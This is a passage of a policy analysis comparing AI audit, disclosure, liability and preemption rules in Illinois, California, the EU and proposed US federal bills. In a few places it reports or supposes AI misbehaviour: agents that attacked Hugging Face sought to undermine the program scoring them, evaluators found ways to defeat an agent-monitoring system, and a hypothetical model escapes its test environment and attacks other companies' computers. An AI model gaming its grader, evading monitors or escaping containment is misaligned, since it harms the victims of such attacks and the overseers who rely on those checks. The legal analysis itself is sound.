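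California lawmakers also removed audit duties from bills on companion chatbots and biased health software. By July 2026, California had not enacted any requirement for independent AI audits, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis *SB 813* (2026). New York lawmakers also dropped an audit duty from the RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

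The EU's Code of Practice goes further than either state, but it applies only to companies that choose to sign it. Signatories must test a model that poses systemic risk in-house and also have independent evaluators test it. They can skip the outside tests if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has been through the full assessment, or if the developer looked early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. Because so few evaluators are available, the second exception could excuse many developers.

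Illinois kept its audit duty, with public support from OpenAI and Anthropic. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from transparency to verification. In Congress, a bipartisan House bill would require security audits by firms that the Commerce Department accredits, according to Representative Lieu's office.

### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly passed a statute that requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the audit's result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with people who understand frontier model safety.

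The developer must provide unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the law, along with any other materials the auditor reasonably needs. It may require the auditor to read them on its own premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions guard against theft, since every outsider with access is another target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

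The auditor's report must cover:

- whether the developer has substantially complied, with an explanation of any material deviation;
- the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority over safety;
- recommendations for better compliance, where the auditor found deviations;
- the methods, the kinds of information reviewed, the people involved and their conflicts of interest.

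The lead auditor must sign the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency.

Those officials may never see the rest, because they can ask for access to the report but the developer can redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Under another clause, unredacted copies held by officials stay out of public records, so the drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some. The law doesn't make clear how officials would get one if the developer objected.

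The audit is also limited to the section of the law on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. The duty to report critical incidents is in a different section. So an auditor could check whether the company followed its own procedures for handling incidents, but would not have to decide whether it should have told the state about an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

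The auditor also does not have to decide whether a model is safe. If a framework promises three biology tests and the company ran all three, the company has complied, even if the tests were poor. The Illinois law guarantees access to "materials" and does not mention running a model. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for federal rules, which the Assembly committee quotes, would have evaluators publish their own view of the risk and say whether the redactions were appropriate. It would also give them access to the company's most capable models. METR wants investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder.

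A developer with a bad audit would be penalized only if the Attorney General sued and proved a violation. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The same limits apply to a developer that skips the audit. If an audit cost $2 million, a developer that cared only about fines would save money by skipping the first one.

### California's approved auditors

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that regulate AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. The first, SB 813, creates "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must set criteria for approving them and procedures for suspending them by 1 January 2028. Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026) gives an earlier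 date for the criteria, 1 May 2027, following Newsom's order that agencies carry out the audit laws faster.

An approved organisation can charge a developer market rates, but its fee cannot depend on what it concludes. Its operations and management must be independent of the developer. It must report each year on its methods and any changes in its funding that affect its independence. The state can suspend it for conflicts of interest, poor records or lapses in cybersecurity.

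The second law, AB 1405, sets up a public registry of auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 auditors must register before they sell or carry out an audit of a company's controls for complying with California law. They must keep their evidence for ten years and disclose gaps in what the company let them see. The disclosure rule is useful because it would let readers tell whether an auditor found no problem or could not look. An auditor who breaks the rules can lose its registration, after notice and a chance to correct the problem.

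AB 1405 bars auditors from reviewing systems they helped build. Someone who worked on the subject of an audit at the developer must also wait 12 months before auditing it. The law puts weaker limits on auditors who want to work for the developer. Earlier versions would have stopped them from taking a job there for 12 months after an audit. The final version stops them only from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so they could take a job with the developer as soon as it ends.

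SB 813 also affects lawsuits over harm from AI systems. An audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Suppose criminals use a model to shut down a hospital, and the hospital sues the developer for negligence. The developer could show the jury a favourable audit as evidence of care. The hospital could reply that the auditor never examined the safeguards that failed, and the jury would decide how much weight the audit deserved.

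### Trading certification for protection from lawsuits

According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), the bill originally would have given developers civil immunity for harm from a model that a state-approved private body had certified. Amendments in May 2025 replaced this with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut. By January 2026 the presumption was gone too. It might have mattered less than it seemed, because someone who sues for negligence already has to prove carelessness.

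In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues for a trade of this kind. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813. Under his proposal, the government would authorise several private bodies, and a developer could choose to submit to one. If that body confirmed that the developer met a heightened standard of care, the developer would gain a safe harbor from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its models. It would still be subject to civil rights and consumer protection laws.

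The safe harbor would not have helped OpenAI if Hugging Face had sued, because no customer was involved. It would matter in the hospital case. With it, the hospital could probably sue only the criminals, who may be in another country or have no money.

Ball's best argument is that a reward could persuade developers to accept closer scrutiny than a legislature would impose. Developers would also learn what the standard required before an accident, rather than from a jury afterwards. Ball doubts that a central regulator could adapt quickly enough, and wants private bodies to compete by trying different methods. These bodies could examine a whole company and its working practices, so a model would not escape scrutiny just because its training fell below a compute threshold. They could also help competing developers share safety research without breaking antitrust law.

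A safe harbor might even reduce the incentive to stay ignorant that worries Ramakrishnan. Engineers would have less reason to avoid a test if its results could not later help a victim of misuse win damages.

The main objection is that the victim, here the hospital, would lose its claim even if the certifier had made an obvious mistake. Developers would also have less reason to look for precautions beyond those the certificate required, which is a stronger version of Weil's complaint about ordinary negligence.

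Competition between certifiers could also lower standards. Suppose a developer expects to pay $300 million in misuse claims. One certifier requires $200 million of new safeguards and another requires $20 million, but both offer the same protection from those claims. The developer would choose the second unless the government noticed that its standard was too low. Ball's proposal includes measures to prevent this, but they depend on officials who can recognise a lax certifier. The government would therefore need much of the expertise that private certification was supposed to save it from building.

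SB 813's final rule is safer for victims, but it gives developers much less reason to volunteer. Some may volunteer anyway because they will already need audits in Illinois. The agency must, where practicable, accept audits prepared for similar requirements, so a developer might use the same work to comply in Illinois and defend itself in California.

### Can an auditor afford to criticise its client?

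Illinois bans fees that depend on an audit's result, but the developer still decides whom to hire next year. If an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer, it loses nothing this year by writing a harsh report, but it might lose $8 million over the following four years. The auditor could not easily replace the client because there are only a few large frontier developers.

Donations can reduce this pressure. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, roughly seven times CAISI's annual budget. But even a well-funded evaluator depends on developers for access to unreleased models, as CAISI does. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship as lopsided, because no uniform rules give evaluators a right of access.

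For example, OpenAI dictated the terms of the review of the Hugging Face attack and gave METR and Redwood Research data on only one week of the agents' activity, according to a New York Times report cited by Blumenthal. An account quoted by Platformer says the reviewers still learned that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the program that scored their work, so that they could undermine it, and not for the answers to the test.

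Employees may also become afraid to talk to evaluators. In the autumn OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was committed to bringing in external assessors. Whoever is right, an auditor will learn less if staff think a candid answer could get them fired. SB 53's whistleblower protection does not mention auditors.

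METR's record offers some reassurance. It publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the pace of research, and its staff found new weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their agents. But the companies had agreed to these reviews, and there is no way to know what METR would have found where it was not invited. METR itself once said, in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that it had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

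The best evidence on how to make auditors independent comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there. Under the usual system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central pool and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

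This is a strong argument for having the state assign auditors, a possibility raised in California's November recommendations. Anthropic has proposed funding evaluators with government money or a shared fund so that none depends on a single developer, which is close to the payment half of the Gujarat reform. Illinois could adopt both state assignment and this kind of funding without changing what its auditors examine.

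The experiment changed several things at once, so assigning auditors might achieve much less without the follow-up checks. Those checks were easier than they would be for AI, since a second inspector could measure the same chimney against the same limit. With so few qualified evaluators, a state might have to assign one that had recently worked for the developer, or one that knew little about the model. Officials could also send a hostile auditor to a company they disliked, though random assignment from an approved list would reduce that danger.

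### Auditing without an agreed standard

Technology companies object that auditors have no settled standards to apply. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups told legislators that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent", with no comprehensive standards for audits or auditors' conduct. In a letter opposing SB 813, the Business Software Alliance (2026) called state approval of auditors premature, because customers and courts might trust an approved auditor whose methods nobody had validated. It preferred international standards and companies' own impact assessments.

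The alliance also warned that voluntary audits could become compulsory in practice. If courts can consider an audit, companies may feel they need one in case someone sues them. The alliance wanted the law to say that the lack of an audit could not by itself establish negligence. The legislature did not add that protection, though SB 813 does bar liability based solely on failing to meet a standard under the law.

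A change the alliance had welcomed caused some of the uncertainty it complained about. Until 24 August, SB 813 would have created a state commission to write standards for auditors. The Chamber objected that seven people could not understand every industry that uses AI, and legislators deleted the commission and its duty to write standards. The final law gives legal weight to audits that follow "identified" standards but does not explain clearly how the agency will identify them.

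Evaluators agree with part of the industry's objection. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to be sure a test result means much outside the specific setting of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems grow more complex. No one can therefore currently know enough to certify that a model is safe, which is another reason to be wary of giving certified developers immunity.

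The objection is much weaker against audits of whether a company kept its promises. An auditor needs no new science to find out whether a developer ran the tests in its framework, kept complete logs or overruled its safety staff. OpenAI, a member of the Business Software Alliance, supported the Illinois law, which requires this kind of audit. But a vague framework gives the auditor little to check.

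Auditors can also test some safeguards directly and find flaws that developers should fix, even before anyone agrees on a general standard for safe models. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for catching misbehaving agents, and found several new ways to do it.

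## How the tools combine in current laws and bills

Transparency duties can help people who sue a developer, because its safety framework and test records may show that it was careless. But the threat of a lawsuit gives the developer a reason to keep those documents vague.

### How one tool strengthens or weakens another

Having someone outside the company write the most important documents is one way to make them more candid. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would make the largest developers hire a government-licensed private assessor. The assessor would send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the company could not soften it first. The department would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, so developers would have less room to write empty ones.

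Assessors might become vague themselves if victims could sue them, so the bill makes them immune from almost every claim over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. The only exception is for claims over death or serious injury, which would require clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. A careless assessor could lose its licence but would owe the victims nothing. The immunity might encourage candour, but it also gives firms that already depend on a handful of clients one less reason to be thorough. Developers would get no immunity.

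The public could not obtain the assessors' reports under freedom of information law. This would do little to hinder a lawsuit already under way, because developers would have to keep unredacted copies for five years and courts can normally order a company to hand over its documents. The secrecy would matter more before a lawsuit, when victims may not know whom to sue.

The bill's duties apply only to developers who meet a compute threshold. It uses the states' figure of 10^26 operations, which the Commerce Department could raise but not lower. That restriction is strange because Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less. Officials also could not use the bill to stop a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, however dangerous it was. But an order against a larger model would normally extend to later models trained substantially on its outputs, so developers could not escape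 the order by distilling the forbidden model into a small one.

An administration friendly to the industry might never seek a fine, so the bill also lets state attorneys general opt in to receive developers' incident reports and sue over violations, although a federal suit over the same violation would block or pause theirs. The maximum fine would be $1 million per violation for each day it continues, which could add up to far more than California's maximum.

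### From the June draft to the November rewrite

The bill began as part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. The draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Its main duties would have applied to frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026).

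Most of the opposition was to the draft's preemption clause. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the clause reached well beyond catastrophic risk, to laws such as California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers warned that the industry would use the clause to get state laws struck down in court (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its preemption clause made it harmful overall.

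On 23 July the sponsors introduced the safety provisions separately as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. They narrowed preemption to transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Lori Trahan's office says this change won the support of the advocacy group Public Knowledge. But the sponsors also dropped the three-year limit, which would make the narrower clause permanent.

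The July text fixes the main weakness in SB 53's incident reporting. Developers would have to report stolen weights or a loss of control within 72 hours even if nobody was hurt, and the bill does not exempt a loss of control during a test. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack under the bill if its models were above the compute threshold.

The bill also replaces California's revenue test. It defines a large developer as one that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Such a developer would need a framework and a yearly audit of whether it had followed that framework. Only very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over three years, would need the licensed assessor, who would judge whether their safeguards were good enough. A start-up that had spent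 $1 billion but sold nothing would still fall outside both categories.

The assessor would accept a developer's precautions if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is looser than Learned Hand's test for negligence, which requires a precaution when it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion in benefits and carries $20 billion in expected harm, and a $50 million safeguard would halve that harm. The model would pass the assessment without the safeguard, but under Hand's test skipping it would be negligent, because it would prevent $10 billion in expected harm. A favourable assessment should therefore not count as proof of reasonable care.

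After the Democrats' election victory, Trahan published an outline of a rewrite on 19 November. Broadband Breakfast reported that the rewrite would let stricter state laws stand. According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, it would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not released the full text by the end of the month. H.R. 9925 will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both houses pass it first.

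### The Senate talks and Anthropic's draft

In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating a bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but its text is not public. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report based on unnamed aides and others close to the talks. Developers would owe a duty of care, which would require them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court.

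Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had been close to a deal on a bill in July. Disagreements with Anthropic held it up, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to proposing a bill*, which relays reporting by Punchbowl. Anthropic wanted mandatory public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to halt models. Klobuchar will have more bargaining power in January, when Republicans lose control of the Senate.

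Anthropic has also shared a draft bill privately with members of Congress. The main public account is *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts. Under the draft, developers would test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents, and outside evaluators would regularly review both the companies and their models. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined stronger rules, including risk assessments before training and evaluators with the same access as employees, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Anthropic may therefore now be willing to accept stricter rules than those in its draft.

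The table uses the official text for the July bill. The other columns rely on press reports and Baker Botts' summary.

| | FRONTIER Act, July text | November rewrite (press reports) | Senate talks (press reports) | Anthropic's draft (law firm's summary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations; spending and revenue tests for heavier duties | No change reported | The most advanced models; no figure reported | Very large models, plus over $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending |
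| Disclosure | Frameworks, model reports, incidents within 72 hours | More incidents; recursive self-improvement | Not settled in July | Safety plans, model reports, major incidents |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit; licensed assessor for the largest developers | Adds audits of recursive self-improvement | Negotiators disagree about who runs the tests | Regular review by registered evaluators |
| Liability | Daily fines; immunity for licensed assessors | No change reported | Duty of care; no report of who could sue | Not described |
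| Power to stop a model | Commerce Secretary can issue an order | No change reported | Government can block a release, subject to court challenge | Commerce Department must ask a federal judge |
| Effect on state law | Bars new duties on three subjects | Overrides only weaker laws | Overrides state AI laws; scope not reported | Overrides some laws on the same three subjects |

The proposals differ most over who decides to stop a model. Under the July text, the Commerce Secretary could order an immediate halt on a preliminary judgement that catastrophe was imminent. The developer could ask the department for a hearing, but unless it had a constitutional claim, no court could review the order until the Secretary made it final. A mistaken order could last up to 45 days before a judge saw it. Anthropic's draft would require the department to persuade a judge first, which protects companies better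 but could delay the halt by hours while a model was copying itself. California's November proposal is a better compromise than either, because the order would take effect immediately and the developer could go straight to court.

The July text would also bar federal officials from using other laws to halt a frontier model on the grounds that a catastrophe is imminent. That might have prevented June's export-control directive against Anthropic, but a future administration could try to avoid the restriction by giving a different reason.

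### The bargain over preemption

Developers want one national rule, and some have offered substantial concessions in return. The Business Software Alliance told California that state approval of AI auditors was premature, but Hendrix lists the group among the supporters of the June draft, which included a system of independent verification organisations. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that disclosure and outside audits already had support from large developers and safety advocates. Anthropic asked Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws without setting federal standards* (2026).

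The July text gives developers much of what they want. Its bar on "new substantive obligations" appears to cover laws already in force, since Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. It would also block California's plans for 48-hour incident reports and state-licensed testers. A state power to order a shutdown is harder to classify, because it is not a disclosure, audit or reporting duty. SB 53's whistleblower protection would probably survive for the same reason, which matters because the FRONTIER Act has none, although the June draft did, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

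States would have to give up their laws before the federal replacements were ready. If the president signed the July bill on 1 March 2027, California would have to stop enforcing the affected duties at once, because the bill sets no later date for preemption. The Commerce Department would have until 28 August to create a system to receive incident reports, and developers would not need a framework until March 2028. The largest developers would have a year to hire an assessor, starting when the department licensed the first one able to take a client. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned of such a gap in June. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, praised the July bill but wanted state laws to remain until their replacements were ready, according to a release archived by Capitol Releases.

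The gap could become permanent if a court struck down the federal disclosure duties, for example on free speech grounds. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the July text does not tie preemption to those duties, so preemption could survive without them. Congress could solve both problems by making each state duty expire only when its federal counterpart takes effect, and revive if a court strikes that counterpart down.

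Floor preemption gives developers less in return for accepting federal duties, because they would still have to follow stricter state ones. If California adopted its 48-hour deadline, a company would have to meet it as well as the federal limit of 72 hours, but it could do both at little extra expense by sending the same report to both governments within 48 hours. Meeting different audit requirements would be more expensive. The bigger drawback for the industry is that any state could still raise its standards, which makes a federal law less valuable to companies that hoped it would set the rules nationwide.

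It is also hard to decide which law is stricter, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide. SB 53's incident rule is clearly weaker than the July bill's, so it would be preempted even under a federal floor. The framework duties are harder to compare. A developer with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $900 million on AI over three years would owe a framework in California but not under the federal bill. A company with $100 million in annual revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over the same period would owe one under the federal bill but not in California. If courts compared the two laws as a whole, one of these companies might not have to produce a framework. If they compared them company by company, both would be covered, but the national rule would be less uniform.

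A House majority could pass a bill that sets a federal floor, but President Trump, who wants a light national standard, could veto it. Lawmakers had not agreed on preemption by 4 December, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). If talks fail, the state laws stay in force, so supporters of stricter rules have less reason than the industry to accept a weak deal.

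### Would injured people still be able to sue?

The FRONTIER Act would not give victims a new right to sue developers, so victims would depend on state law. The June draft expressly preserved common law remedies, which include negligence claims, according to a summary of it. The July text does not mention those remedies, but it does preserve "generally applicable" state laws that do not target AI developers, and negligence law fits that description well.

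A strict liability law such as Rhode Island's bill does not fit, because it specifically targets AI developers. It would probably still survive, because the preemption clause covers only disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, not a duty to pay for injuries.

A lawsuit becomes more doubtful as it gets closer to those subjects. For example, a hospital might argue that a developer was negligent because it never warned anyone that its agents had been escaping. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a federal law barring certain state "requirements" for medical devices also barred some injury lawsuits. The developer could cite that decision to argue that a verdict for the hospital would create a new disclosure duty. The hospital should have the better argument because the bill preserves general law, but Congress could avoid the dispute by explicitly preserving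 tort claims.

The November rewrite should be safer for victims because it would preserve stricter state laws, though the final wording could change that. Baker Botts lists the same three subjects for Anthropic's draft and does not mention tort claims. The Senate bill carries the greatest risk because victims could lose their current negligence claims and get nothing in return if it broadly overrode state law and only the government could enforce its duty of care. The reported terms don't settle either point.

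### A $40 million escape

Suppose a developer with $300 million in annual revenue trains a model using 3 × 10^26 operations. During a test, the model breaks out of its closed environment and attacks other companies' computers, which costs businesses $40 million. Nobody is hurt, and the model does not deceive its developer.

Under **SB 53**, the company is a frontier developer because its training run is three times California's threshold. But its revenue is below $500 million, so it does not need a safety framework. It does not have to report the escape either, because the escape caused no injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage. If the company releases the model, it must publish a transparency report, but the report need not mention the escape. The result would be the same under New York's and Illinois's laws.

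**The EU AI Act.** The model's training compute was 30 times the EU's threshold, and the Act has no revenue test. If the company offers the model in the EU, it must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks and protect it against theft. It is less clear whether the company must report the escape, because people dispute what counts as a serious incident. The maximum fine would be €15 million, because that is more than 3% of the company's revenue ($9 million), and none of it would go to the victims.

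**Negligence law.** Of the four, only negligence law could make the company compensate its victims. Suppose a better network barrier would have cost $1.5 million and prevented the escape, which had a 5% chance of happening:

5% × $40 million = $2 million

The expected harm was greater than the cost of the barrier, so under Hand's test the company was careless. But victims can sue only if they find out whose model attacked them. If they had only a 50% chance of finding out, the company's expected payment was $1 million, and it saved $500,000 on average by skipping the barrier. Some victims might recover nothing even if they identified the company. If $25 million of the loss fell on shops whose own computers were unharmed but whose payment provider was down, many courts would treat that part as purely financial and refuse compensation.

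Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the company would have to report the loss of control to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. If it reported 30 days late, it could face a fine of up to $30 million. The bill does not define loss of control, so the company might argue that it never lost control because it could have switched the model off. To halt the model, the department would need to find an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so the $40 million loss alone would not be enough.

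The company's other duties under the bill would depend on its spending. It would need a framework and a yearly audit if it had spent $1.5 billion on AI development over three years, but not if it had spent $800 million. In both cases it would be too small to need the licensed assessor, so no outsider would have to judge whether its test environment was secure. Anthropic's draft would probably not cover the company, because even $1.5 billion over three years averages only $500 million a year.

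The report would not solve the victims' problem, because it would be confidential and the bill does not require anyone to warn them. A state attorney general who had opted in might see it and alert them, but would not have to. A duty to notify the businesses whose systems the model had entered would let them sue. That would raise the company's expected payment to as much as $2 million, enough to make the $1.5 million barrier worth buying.
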